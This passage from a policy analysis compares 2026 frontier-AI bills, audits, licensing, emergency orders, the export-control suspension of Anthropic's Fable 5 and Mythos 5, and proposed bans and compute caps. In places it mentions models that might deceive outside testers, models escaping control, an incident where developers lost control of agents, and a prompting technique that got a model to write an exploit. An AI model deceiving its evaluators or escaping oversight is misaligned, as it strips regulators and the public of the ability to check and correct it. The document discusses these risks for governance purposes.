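Illinois will require yearly independent audits from 2028, which goes further than anything in the California or New York laws. The FRONTIER Act as introduced would override this requirement and the states' incident-reporting duties. Trahan's outline would preserve more protective state laws, so lawyers would have to compare the Illinois audit with the federal one. Illinois might keep its audit if it was stricter or covered more companies, but a requirement that merely duplicated the federal audit would be harder to defend.

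If Congress passed the federal bill in July 2027, large developers would have until July 2028 to hire their first compliance auditor. Illinois's audit requirement would already have begun by then. A company could save work by using one audit for both if both governments accepted the same evidence.

Two California bills deal with the auditors themselves. AB 1405, as introduced in 2025, required AI auditors to enrol with a state agency, which would publish a register and take complaints about misconduct. The register would help customers find out who an auditor was, but enrolment is little evidence of an auditor's competence.

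In its original form, SB 813 had the state's attorney general approve private organisations to certify AI models. A developer could use a model's certificate as a defence if someone sued over an injury or damaged property. This gave companies a strong reason to seek certification voluntarily, but it also meant that a careless certifier could leave an injured person with no one to sue. The legislature later amended the bill.

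The House bill instead protects licensed IVOs from lawsuits over catastrophes involving models they assessed. The only exception is for death or serious injury caused by an IVO's wilful misconduct, which the victim must prove by clear and convincing evidence. Without some protection, few organisations might accept the work, since one mistake could cost more than they will ever earn. But this protection is very broad. An IVO that was merely incompetent would owe the victims nothing, and even wilful misconduct would not make it liable for property damage alone.

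### Can anyone measure the risk?

Critics of mandatory audits can point out that the science behind them is immature. An IVO has no accepted method for turning the results of a hacking test into a yearly probability of disaster, and a model that can deceive its developer might deceive an outside tester too.

Fathom accepts that AI is hard to measure and argues that this is a reason to license competing IVOs, which can improve their methods over time. King wants Congress to strengthen the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's AI testing body, so it can supply shared methods. An earlier draft of the legislation would have given the center $100 million a year through fiscal year 2029. The FRONTIER Act lets the Under Secretary set up expert panels on particular risks to advise on granting and revoking licences.

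These replies work well for some standards and poorly for others. An auditor can establish whether a company encrypted its weights, ran the tests it promised and acted on the results. But it cannot reliably tell whether the remaining chance of a pandemic is 1 in 2,000 or 1 in 20,000, and the bill's benefit test may depend on that difference. Until methods improve, relying on process and design standards for most duties would be safer. For risks they cannot measure well, IVOs could publish ranges instead of a single verdict that the risk is acceptable.

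### Auditors who depend on their clients

Auditors depend on developers for business, and a developer can drop its auditor after a harsh report. The House bill addresses only the more obvious forms of this dependence. For compliance audits, it bars the auditor and the developer from having a financial stake in each other, and it bars fees that depend on the result. An IVO must disclose its funding and show that it is independent of the AI industry to get a licence. Government auditors would report to Congress each year on whether IVOs remain independent.

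An IVO would still want its clients to hire it again. Only a handful of companies are likely to fall into the top tier, so one client might provide most of an IVO's income. King argues that competition will reward good work, because no developer wants a slow or incompetent IVO, and the government can revoke the licence of one that does shoddy work. But developers may also prefer a lenient IVO.

Revocation is a weak deterrent when disasters are rare. If an independent verification organization wrongly approves a model with a 1-in-1,000 yearly chance of causing a catastrophe, there is a 99% chance that the model will not have caused one after ten years. Regulators would therefore have to catch bad work by repeating assessments and studying near misses, which the bill allows through its provision for extra assessments.

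Brundage and colleagues suggest stronger protections: standard contracts that stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, waiting periods for staff who move between auditors and developers, and payment arrangements that make auditors less dependent on the companies they examine. They also want a nonprofit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the board that oversees the auditors of American public companies, with the power to withdraw accreditation. If the government assigned each IVO and paid it from a levy on developers, the IVO would need to please the government instead of its client, which could be a problem if officials were eager to see a national champion succeed.

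### Standards that fall behind

Rules written today might preserve methods that later stop working, or the methods of the companies that helped write them. King and Fathom both praise the FRONTIER Act for leaving technical tests out of the statute. Besides the yearly review of framework requirements, the bill requires the Under Secretary to revoke an IVO's licence if new technology makes its methods obsolete. The EU code is similarly flexible, because signatories can replace listed security measures with others that achieve the same objectives.

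Incumbents could still gain an advantage in less formal ways. The House bill tells developers to explain how they incorporate "widely-accepted national, international, and industry approaches", and the largest laboratories wrote many of the industry approaches. Their former staff may also join IVOs and bring the same habits with them. Smaller newcomers would at least not be assessed by an IVO until they reached the top tier.

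A newcomer might keep dangerous biology out of its training data so that its model never learns it, while the established companies train on everything and block dangerous answers afterwards. A design standard that required such blocking would make the newcomer install a filter it might not need. Under a performance standard, the newcomer could instead show that experts had tried and failed to get dangerous help from its model, if the IVO accepted a test it had not used before.

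## Licences, review periods and emergency orders

An auditor can find fault with a model, but only the government can order a developer to stop. Under a licence, a developer can't release a model until an official approves it. An emergency order applies to a model already on the market, which stays there until an official orders its removal. A review period is milder than a licence. The developer waits for a set time while officials examine the model, and can then release it unless the officials have the power to object and do so.

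### Who loses when the evidence is unclear

The choice between requiring a licence and relying on emergency orders matters most when the evidence is inconclusive. Suppose experts who test the imagined developer's 3×10^26 FLOP model cannot agree whether it would help someone make a pathogen. Under a licensing rule, the model stays in the company because the developer cannot show that it is safe enough, whereas a government with only emergency powers cannot stop sales because it cannot show that the model is dangerous.

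Licence reviews also delay safe models. Kumar and Manning's median forecast is that 23 new models will pass 10^26 FLOP in 2027. Reviewing each one for 90 days would cause a combined delay of 2,070 days across all the models, and 30-day reviews would cause a combined delay of 690 days. By comparison, the one known emergency suspension in the United States took two models off the market for 18 days each, a combined 36 days.

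If a model brings society $2 billion a year, delaying its release by 90 days for a review costs up to $490 million. The real loss is usually smaller, because customers can keep using the previous model. If the new model adds only $200 million a year over the old one, the delay costs about $49 million. If reviewers catch half of the dangerous models, even a $490 million delay is worthwhile when a model's chance of causing a pandemic that kills 1 million people exceeds about 1 in 13,000. For a disaster that costs $1 billion, the chance would have to be about 99%.

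Officials who grant licences will probably be too cautious, because the public will blame them for a disaster they approved but will rarely notice a useful model they delayed. An overworked office might make the opposite mistake and approve almost everything. Officials with emergency powers must first learn of a danger, so they will tend to act late, and in their hurry they may stop a model on weak evidence. Acting late is especially harmful with open-weight models, because officials cannot recall copies people have already downloaded.

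### Licensing proposals since 2023

In May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license AI development above a certain scale of capability. That September, the subcommittee's leaders, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, published a framework that proposed an independent body to license developers of sophisticated general-purpose models. In 2025 they introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would give the work to the Department of Energy, which has some of the world's fastest supercomputers and long experience of national security research.

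According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, the department would have 90 days from enactment to start testing models trained with more than 10^26 operations. It would look for loss of control, use as a weapon by foreign adversaries, threats to critical infrastructure and "scheming behavior". Developers would have to hand over code, training data and model weights on request. A developer that refused, or that released a model without complying, would pay at least $1 million a day. The same rule would apply to open-weight releases.

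It is less clear whether a model could fail. Nextgov says a model would have to meet safety criteria before it could enter commerce. Biometric Update describes a ban on deployment "unless the developer is complying" with the programme, which produces a risk report for the developer. On that description, a company that handed over everything required and received an alarming report might still be free to release its model, so the bill would make testing compulsory without requiring a licence. The department would have 360 days to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, including possible licensing requirements. The programme would also have to draw up options for government control, including nationalisation, in case superintelligence looked likely. It would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

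An earlier bill, US Congress' *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024), would have given regulators a clearer power to refuse, but it expired at the end of that Congress. Under the bill, an office in the Commerce Department could review a model trained with more than 10^26 operations and prohibit its deployment if the developer had not done enough to reduce chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber risks. The office had 90 days for the review and five more to announce the result. A developer whose model was prohibited could request a second review on the same timetable, so it might wait 190 days for a final answer. But the office could prohibit deployment only after determining that the risks were insufficiently mitigated, which put much of the burden of proof back on the government.

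Both bills rely on tests before release, which cannot find every problem. Daniel Ho of Stanford, quoted in Biometric Update, calls such testing important but not enough, and wants developers to also report what goes wrong after release. Officials could also set criteria that no developer can meet, which would make the licence requirement a ban in practice.

### The voluntary review of June 2026

President Trump's order of 2 June 2026 is narrower than either bill. The government decides whether a model is a "covered frontier model" by evaluating its "advanced cyber capabilities", so a model that was dangerous only in biology would apparently fall outside the process. The government then asks the developer of a covered model for up to 30 days of access before the model is released to "other trusted partners", according to the text Burg and Worcester quote. That release comes before the public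 one, so the 30 days limit the government's head start and do not set a minimum wait for ordinary customers.

The developer and the government choose the trusted partners together. The aim is for organisations running critical infrastructure to find and repair weaknesses in their software before attackers get the same model. Burg and Worcester note that the order does not specify which criteria the evaluators will use or what the government will do if they find a serious danger.

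The largest developers seem to have cooperated at first. OpenAI delayed the full launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request and limited access to a small group of vetted partners, according to The Straits Times' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*. Altman said that extensive safety testing was "not a bad idea" but objected to the government picking the customers. In *Redeploying Fable 5*, published on 30 June 2026, Anthropic promised officials early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and staff to help test them.

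Neither example shows that a company gave the government the full 30 days. Because the order promises confidentiality, outsiders have little way of checking whether developers have kept to it since July. Anthropic made its promise on the day the Commerce Department lifted an order against two of its models, so the promise may not have been entirely voluntary.

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

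Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share an underlying model, on 9 June, a week after Trump signed the order. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the general public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small number of partners for defensive cybersecurity. Government testers had helped look for ways around Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before the launch, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

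The government then learned that Amazon researchers had reported a way of prompting Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that exploited one. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the Secretary of Commerce, requiring it to get a licence before giving either model to any foreign national anywhere, including its own employees. The requirement applied "until further notice" and carried criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Spencer Fane, puts the time to comply at roughly 90 minutes. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

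Lutnick had imposed a licence requirement, but it worked as an emergency order because it named one company, took effect at once and stopped models that were already in use.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 authorises interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations lets the department tell a particular company that it needs a licence because its product might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries. Freifeld reported for Reuters that Lutnick warned of an "unacceptable risk" of such diversion in China, Russia or other countries of concern.

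Both grounds look weak. A customer who sends a question to Fable 5 gets an answer but never sees the model's weights or source code, so Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls it a considerable stretch to treat this as a release of the technology. The Commerce Department had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to cloud software was not an export. Mayer Brown adds that Congress is considering a bill to let the department regulate remote access, which would hardly be needed if the department already had that power. The military intelligence rule applies to specific countries, but the letter covered Canadians as well as Russians.

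The department's best reply is probably that a foreign laboratory could distil the model by collecting enough of its answers. According to the Harvard Law Review, the treatment of ordinary software weakens this argument. People can sometimes reconstruct source code from a finished program, yet the regulations do not treat giving the program to a foreigner in the United States as an export.

Rep. Liccardo's office asked in its *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026) whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process in the same statute. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of export controls, later told a House committee that there had been no interagency review and that the law did not require one, according to S&P Global (2026).

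Anthropic and the government also disagreed about the danger. Anthropic found that less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried, including its small Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit. The company had an interest in this result, but it named the models, so others can check it. A senior official told Fox Business that Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to the problem had led to the controls. That complaint is about the company's conduct and could be fair even if the vulnerabilities were minor.

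On 26 June, Lutnick cited "significant progress" and allowed certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5 again, according to Fortune (2026). He withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on releases of future models. It had also trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocked harmless programming requests more often. A customer with employees in Canada had sued over the controls on 23 June, a week before they ended.

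### Two designs for an emergency order

Anthropic's statement of 12 June supported letting the government block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Congress now has two versions of that process to consider. One is Section 8 of Office of Rep. Trahan's *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), as introduced in July. The other is Anthropic's own draft, which the company has shown privately to lawmakers. The table's description of the draft is based on Baker Botts and on CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, a Reuters story based on Politico's reporting.

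| | FRONTIER Act, Section 8 | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Size of harm | More than $1 billion in property damage, or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, in one incident | More than $1 billion in damage, or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured |
| Cause of harm | Help with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon; a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight; escape from control | A biological weapon, a cyberattack, or escape from control |
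| Who decides | The Secretary of Commerce | A federal judge in Washington, at the Commerce Department's request |
| Evidence | A preliminary determination for a provisional order; a written finding of fact for a final one | The department must convince the judge; the standard of proof is not public |
| Duration | 45 days, then 90 days, renewable | Not public |
| Appeal | A hearing at the department, then the federal district court and appeals court in Washington | Not public |
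| Penalties | Up to $10 million per violation per day; up to 10 years in prison for wilful violations | Not public |

Both require about the same amount of harm, but Anthropic's list of causes is shorter. It leaves out chemical and nuclear weapons, as well as crimes such as large-scale extortion by a model that is acting without supervision but has not escaped anyone's control.

Under Section 8, the Secretary must normally give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem before issuing a provisional order, unless the danger is too imminent to wait. The order then follows this timetable.

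| Day | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | The developer receives the provisional order, which takes effect |
| 10 | Last day for the developer to request a hearing |
| 40 | Latest date for the Secretary's decision, if the request arrived on day 10 |
| 45 | The provisional order lapses unless the Secretary has issued a final order |
| 135 | A final order issued on day 45 lapses unless the Secretary renews it |

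The 135 days are a maximum before any renewal, because a final order replaces the provisional one, and a provisional order also lapses seven days after the Secretary rules on the hearing. If the developer got its hearing decision on day 20, the Secretary would have to issue any final order by day 27, and that order would lapse by day 117. The Secretary can renew a final order for 90 days at a time without limit, but each renewal needs a new finding based on current facts.

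If an order halted the imagined developer's training run for the full 135 days and the company found no other use for its 100,000 chips, it would lose $729 million in rental value at the middle price. The Secretary could instead issue a milder order that restricts only certain users, purposes or means of access. Every order must describe any correction that would remove the danger, and the Secretary has 14 days to answer a request to lift it. In June, a restriction on finding software vulnerabilities might have dealt with the Amazon report without cutting off people who used Fable 5 to draft contracts.

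To limit evasion, an order under Section 8 also covers fine-tuned versions of the model and any later model trained in substantial part on its outputs, unless the Secretary decides otherwise. The order binds the developer, its affiliates and anyone who knowingly acts with them. It would not bind someone unconnected to them who had already downloaded an open-weight model.

### Political misuse, slow courts and late action

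The Secretary of Commerce is a political appointee, and the June suspension shows why that worries people. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that the Department of War had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk in February, which led some to speculate that the government was targeting the company. No public evidence proves this, but Lutnick's letter gave so few reasons that targeting was hard to rule out.

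Section 8 would require the Secretary to give reasons for orders, send every order to Congress within three days and publish the final ones. At a hearing, the Secretary would have to show the developer the information behind the order and demonstrate that "adequate evidence" supports it. These protections would be weaker at the start, when a developer may need them most. The Secretary would not have to publish a provisional order, and could issue one without a technical assessment or the agreement of the Under Secretary for AI Security. Except for constitutional claims, no court could review it until there was a final order, and the court could overturn that order only if it was arbitrary or otherwise unlawful.

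An 18-day suspension, like the one in June, could therefore begin and end before the Secretary had to rule on the hearing and before a court could review the evidence. The duty to give notice and a chance to fix the problem would probably have helped Anthropic more than any right of appeal.

Anthropic's draft would require a judge's approval before the Secretary could issue an emergency order. A model that has escaped its developer could do a lot of damage during a court delay, but federal judges can issue temporary restraining orders within hours in urgent cases, so the delay need not be long if the final text allows for them. The judge would still have to weigh technical claims from a department and a company that both know far more about the model than the judge does. A compromise would let the Secretary act alone for, say, seven days and require a judge's approval for anything longer.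 That would allow a quick response to a real emergency and would have brought the June case before a court by the 19th.

Neither proposal clearly rules out another letter like the one Lutnick sent in June. Section 8 would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. Lutnick cited a different reason, diversion to foreign military intelligence, so a later Secretary could send the same letter and argue that Section 8 did not apply. Anthropic's draft reportedly forbids every department except Commerce to suspend a model. But Commerce sent the June letter, and it is unclear from the published accounts whether it could still use export law.

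Other critics think the trigger is too high. *Congress moves at tech pace* argues that under the FRONTIER Act the government would learn of many incidents but could act only on large ones. The attack on Hugging Face would probably have had to be reported, but the government could not have issued an order without evidence that a catastrophe was present or impending. The harm must also come from a single incident. If a model were likely to carry out 100 separate thefts of $50 million each, the losses would total $5 billion, but no single theft would come near the threshold.

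Supporters can answer that the Secretary could treat an escape that hurt nobody as a warning of something worse. For lesser failings, the Attorney General could seek fines or a court order to make a developer follow its own framework. Neither power covers a developer that faithfully follows an inadequate framework while its model poses a serious but not imminent danger. Lowering the threshold for an emergency order would cover this case, but it would also give a political appointee more occasions to stop a company's product. A power to order specific corrections would avoid that problem. Anthropic's draft lists fewer causes, so it would leave at least as large a gap. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, according to CNA.

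All of this depends on officials who can judge a model quickly, and *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* criticises the bill on that point. Section 8 requires a technical assessment before a final order only if the Secretary has already published methods for such assessments. A Secretary who never published methods could suspend a model for months without an assessment. Congress could prevent this by setting a deadline for publishing the first methods, as the bill already does for the rules on safety frameworks.

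## Where regulation becomes a ban, and the case for each

A legislature can write a rule that allows AI training on paper and prevents it in practice. Three questions help to tell a standard from a ban:

- Can a developer meet the condition with present knowledge?
- If it cannot, does the restriction end on a stated event?
- Who must show what?

A rule is a standard if at least one developer can meet its requirements and then go ahead, however expensive compliance is. Otherwise it is a ban, and a ban is a pause only if something specific will end it. When the evidence is unclear, the side with the burden of proof loses.

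The table applies the questions to four cases. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, a September 2026 bill, has two rows because it contains a temporary prohibition and a permanent one.

| Rule | Can a developer meet it now? | What ends it? | Who must show what? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licence that demands proof of safety | No | Nothing stated | The developer must prove that a catastrophe is very unlikely | Ban in practice |
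| The Act's pause on advanced AI | No | A new department is staffed and has written its rules | The government need only show that paused work took place | Temporary ban |
| The Act's ban on superintelligence | No | Nothing, unless Congress repeals it | The government must show that the system fits the definition | Permanent ban |
| Limit on growth in training compute | Yes, by waiting | Each size of run becomes legal on a predictable date | The government need only show that the run was too large | Delay |
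| Fixed international cap | Only below the cap | Nothing, unless the parties revise it | The government need only show that the run went over | Ban above the cap |

### A licence that nobody can obtain

Suppose the imagined developer needs a licence for its 3×10^26 FLOP run, and must first prove that the model's yearly chance of causing a pandemic is below 1 in 130,000. A statistical rule of thumb is that n years without a failure give 95% confidence that the yearly chance is below 3/n. If experience is the only acceptable evidence, the developer would therefore need about 390,000 years of safe operation.

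Aircraft makers can draw on a long record of flights and known kinds of failure. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, point out that advanced AI has no such record and may fail in ways nobody can predict. Nobody knows when someone will find another accepted way to prove safety, and until then the licence is a ban.

The agency could turn this condition into a standard by asking for evidence that developers can produce. It might require that outside biologists try and fail to get dangerous help from the model over 60 days. A developer could meet that requirement, but doing so would show much less than the original condition requires.

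### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the Senate version, S. 5493, on 23 September 2026, and Representative Greg Casar introduced H.R. 10538 in the House the next day, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* (2026). Both bills went to committee and will expire in January unless this Congress passes them.

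The pause would apply to systems trained with at least 10^25 operations, a threshold that the head of a new Department of Artificial Intelligence would adjust each year. During the pause, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune such a system, or deploy one that was not already released. The pause would end once the department was fully staffed and had written safety rules, according to Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (2026). A developer could not shorten it by showing that its model was safe.

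The bill states what ends the pause, but developers don't control that event. A president who disliked the department could prolong the pause by leaving posts empty, though companies would press hard to have them filled. The bill could remove most of this uncertainty by also setting a final date, after which the pause would lapse unless Congress renewed it.

"No one is coming to take away your ChatGPT," Casar said, and the pause seems to leave released models in service. But its ban on modifying them could hinder new safeguards. In June, Anthropic trained a new filter to block a technique that Amazon's researchers had found. Training that filter under the pause would probably be legal only if it counted as a separate, smaller system.

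After the pause, companies would need authorisation to develop advanced models and approval to deploy them, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* (2026). Scripps News reports that each company would also need a federal charter, and that regulators could examine its models and premises and question its employees. The criteria the department wrote would determine whether this was a standard or another ban.

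The permanent ban depends on the definition of superintelligence, which the sponsors narrowed within three weeks. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary from 3 September, included systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could easily be modified to do so. By the time they introduced the bill, a system had to exceed human performance "across most domains", according to the press release in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. Both versions also include systems able to disempower humanity.

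Neither summary specifies which humans the systems would be compared with. Some 2026 models might already qualify if the benchmark is an average adult, but probably not if it is the best specialist in each field. The Standard adds that the bill would restrict systems that could help create superintelligence. A broad reading of that could include the coding models that AI companies use every day.

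The penalties make this vagueness more serious. Individuals who recklessly break certain provisions could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could lose their charters and have to surrender their technology for destruction. A cautious company might therefore give up work that the sponsors never meant to forbid.

Two bills show how differently Congress could respond to the same worries. In March, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a moratorium on AI data centres. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from Sanders' office, presents it as a "reasonable pause" in AI development. The Stop Rogue AI Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler announced on 9 September, would instead have the National Institute of Standards and Technology write guidelines for finding and controlling AI agents, according to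 WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

### Limits on growth

A growth limit would let training runs get larger, but more slowly. For example, a law could cap runs at 5×10^26 FLOP, the size of Grok 4's, and double the cap each year, whereas the largest runs would otherwise grow fivefold a year.

| Years after the start | Largest run without the limit | Largest run with the limit |
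|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5×10^26 | 5×10^26 |
| 1 | 2.5×10^27 | 1×10^27 |
| 2 | 1.25×10^28 | 2×10^27 |
| 3 | 6.3×10^28 | 4×10^27 |

A developer that wanted to use 2.5×10^27 FLOP would wait about 2.3 years instead of one. It would not have to prove anything about the model, so the limit only delays a run of any given size.

Abilities would still improve quickly. If algorithms also become three times as efficient each year, effective compute (operations adjusted for better algorithms) would grow sixfold a year under the limit, compared with fifteenfold without it.

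The baseline affects competition. If each company could only double its own last run each year, a newcomer at 10^25 FLOP would need 5.6 years to reach Grok 4's size, and by then the leaders' runs would be 50 times larger. A single ceiling for all companies would avoid holding newcomers back this way.

### Fixed international caps

Several groups have proposed treaties that would cap training runs worldwide. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals, four of which specify amounts of compute. The paper distinguishes strict thresholds, above which training is prohibited, from regulated thresholds, above which it needs a licence or monitoring.

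The four are a draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, the plan by Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, and Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*. The last column shows what each would mean for the imagined run of 3×10^26 FLOP.

| Proposal | Prohibited above | Regulated above | The imagined run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP, with monitoring | Prohibited |
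| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | No figure | Prohibited |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP, with a licence | Small enough for a licence, but the cluster is too fast |
| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP, with a licence | Needs a licence |

Miotti and colleagues also prohibit processing speeds above 10^19 FLOP/s. The imagined developer's cluster of 100,000 chips exceeds that limit, with a combined peak of about 9.9×10^19 FLOP/s, but falls just under Aguirre's limit of 10^20. At the lower speed limit, a run would need more than three years to reach 10^27 FLOP, so a developer would usually reach the speed limit first.

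The strict caps span a factor of a thousand, from 10^24, which would have prohibited all 33 models on Epoch AI's list, to 10^27, which would have prohibited none. Even the highest cap is close to the present frontier, because the largest run would pass it within about five months if runs grew fivefold a year from Grok 4's size. The proposals therefore disagree about whether to hold training runs at roughly their current size or return them to the size of several years ago.

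Three of the proposals combine a standard with a ban. They let developers train under supervision within a hundredfold range of compute and prohibit all training above it.

A fixed cap would also have to fall as algorithms improve. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose that an expert panel lower it whenever a model reaches a given score on broad tests with less compute than before. If efficiency tripled each year, a cap of 10^27 FLOP would fall to 10^25 in about four years. A company that had lawfully trained a model with 10^26 FLOP could then be barred from doing another run of the same size. Enforcement would also get harder, because inspectors would have to look for much smaller hidden data centres.

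### The argument for a ban

The case for prohibition has three premises and a conclusion:

1. No available standard can show that the next scale of training is safe.
2. A failure at that scale could be irreversible.
3. Competition will erode any standard that lets development continue.
4. Therefore, governments should forbid it.

The first premise is strong for unfamiliar dangers. Al Ramiah and colleagues argue that tests for dangerous abilities cannot find failure modes that nobody has thought of. The premise is weaker for familiar dangers, since biologists can test whether a model gives useful help with a pathogen, even if they cannot convert the result into an exact probability.

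The premise also causes a problem for caps, because nobody can show that a run just under 10^25 FLOP is safe either. Al Ramiah and colleagues rely on capability tests, with a large safety margin, to decide how far the cap should move. Before every earlier increase in scale, nobody could show that it would be safe, and none of those increases did catastrophic harm. That record is only weak reassurance, because the ability to automate AI research is new.

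Some people inside the industry agree with the sponsors about irreversibility. Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind software engineer speaking for himself, called an "existential catastrophe for humanity" the most likely outcome of the current path, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank that opposes the bill, calls many of the most dire risks speculative (ITIF, 2026). The Hugging Face attack showed that developers can lose control of their agents, though people regained control in that case.

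The possibility of an irreversible failure can still justify waiting. Suppose that a one-year pause costs the world $1 trillion in lost benefits, and that safety research during the year halves the chance of a disaster that kills all 8 billion people. At $13 million a life, the pause is worth its cost if the chance of disaster without it is above about 1 in 52,000. Scholz evidently puts the chance far higher and ITIF would presumably put it much lower, and no current test can settle which of them is right.

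The calculation assumes that the year's research succeeds. If nobody learns how to make the next model safer, the danger is as great when the pause ends as when it began. A temporary ban therefore needs a research programme to go with it.

Competition has weakened voluntary promises. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes an industry in which a company that slows down alone would lose ground to its rivals. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, quotes earlier promises by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to halt or delay work that outpaced their safeguards, and says that none of them has taken meaningful steps to honour them. That is a little harsh on OpenAI, which had paused some training in August.

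A mandatory standard removes much of this pressure within one country, because every rival has to meet it. The pressure remains between countries, under bans as well as standards. ITIF argues that China will not stop developing advanced AI because the United States does. A country that breaks a ban may gain even more than one that breaks a standard, because rivals that obey the ban have stopped advancing. The Act is meant to address this by making international agreements and export controls part of US policy.

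Supporters of a ban have one good reply, which is that a company can quietly weaken its safety framework but can't easily dispute that it has exceeded a numerical cap.

Even if all three premises hold, they support forbidding the next scale of training only until the evidence improves. The case for a permanent ban also has to claim that adequate evidence will never come, or that superintelligence would be harmful even under human control. Sanders hints at the second claim when he says that a handful of "Big Tech oligarchs" must not decide humanity's future. But his objection is to who would own the technology, and public control might address that as well as a ban would.

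### The argument for standards

Defenders of standards start with the benefits of AI. ITIF's president, Daniel Castro, says that AI's benefits are already tangible and that more capable systems could speed up medical research and lower costs for families. But the tangible benefits come from existing models, and a ban on larger ones would leave most of those in use. The ban would sacrifice whatever the next models add, which is about as hard to predict as their dangers.

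Risk also varies between models. The Act's pause would stop the harmless video generator from the earlier comparison but miss the risky biological model. A standard based on tests could treat each model according to its dangers. This is probably the best argument against a general pause, although tests can only find the dangers that testers know to look for.

Another argument is that governments can tighten standards as evidence comes in. Under the FRONTIER Act, the government could respond to a pattern of escapes with a binding rule within about a year, but effective compute could grow fifteenfold in that time. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compares political institutions to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. Tightening the rules later works only if the first serious failures are small enough to recover from, as the Hugging Face attack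 was.

Opponents of bans also say that a ban is harder to enforce and to lift. They are only partly right about enforcement. A cap is easier to check than a standard, because inspectors can count chips and measure how long they run instead of judging the quality of safety work. Koopmanschap and Barten treat shutting down all monitored chips as a reliable last resort when inspectors cannot tell what the chips are doing. But a ban gives developers more reason to hide or move abroad, because they have no legal way to do the work.

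The claim that a ban is hard to lift is stronger. Under a standard, each model can go ahead as soon as it complies, but a ban stays until officials or legislators lift it, and they may fear being blamed for what follows.

### Whether a pause stores up a jump

Critics of a pause often warn of an "overhang". Chips and algorithms keep improving while nobody is allowed to train a large model, so the first model after the pause could be far more capable than the last one before it.

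The size of the jump depends on what the pause stops. At the rates used above, effective compute grows 225-fold in two years. Without a pause, developers take that growth in steps, and regulators can study each new model. If a two-year pause stopped only large training runs, the whole increase could arrive at once. If it also slowed growth in available computing power to 2× a year and efficiency gains to 1.5× a year, the jump would be ninefold.

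The higher figure is probably an overestimate. Companies buy chips with money they expect new models to earn, so a long pause would make them buy fewer. The pause would also prevent the large experiments behind some algorithmic improvements.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act seems to leave companies free to build data centres and to test new algorithms on models trained with fewer than 10^25 operations, so AI capability could make a fairly large jump if the ban were lifted. Sanders's data-centre moratorium would reduce the supply of new hardware. The proposals by Scher and by Al Ramiah and their colleagues would cap global chip production.

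A legislature could also stagger the restart, for example by limiting the first new runs to twice the size of the largest earlier one and raising the ceiling each year. A gradual restart makes the objection much weaker, though it remains serious for a pause that covers only training and ends all at once. Supporters add that safety research would continue during the pause, though researchers could study only the models that already existed.

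### The pacing proposals of 2026

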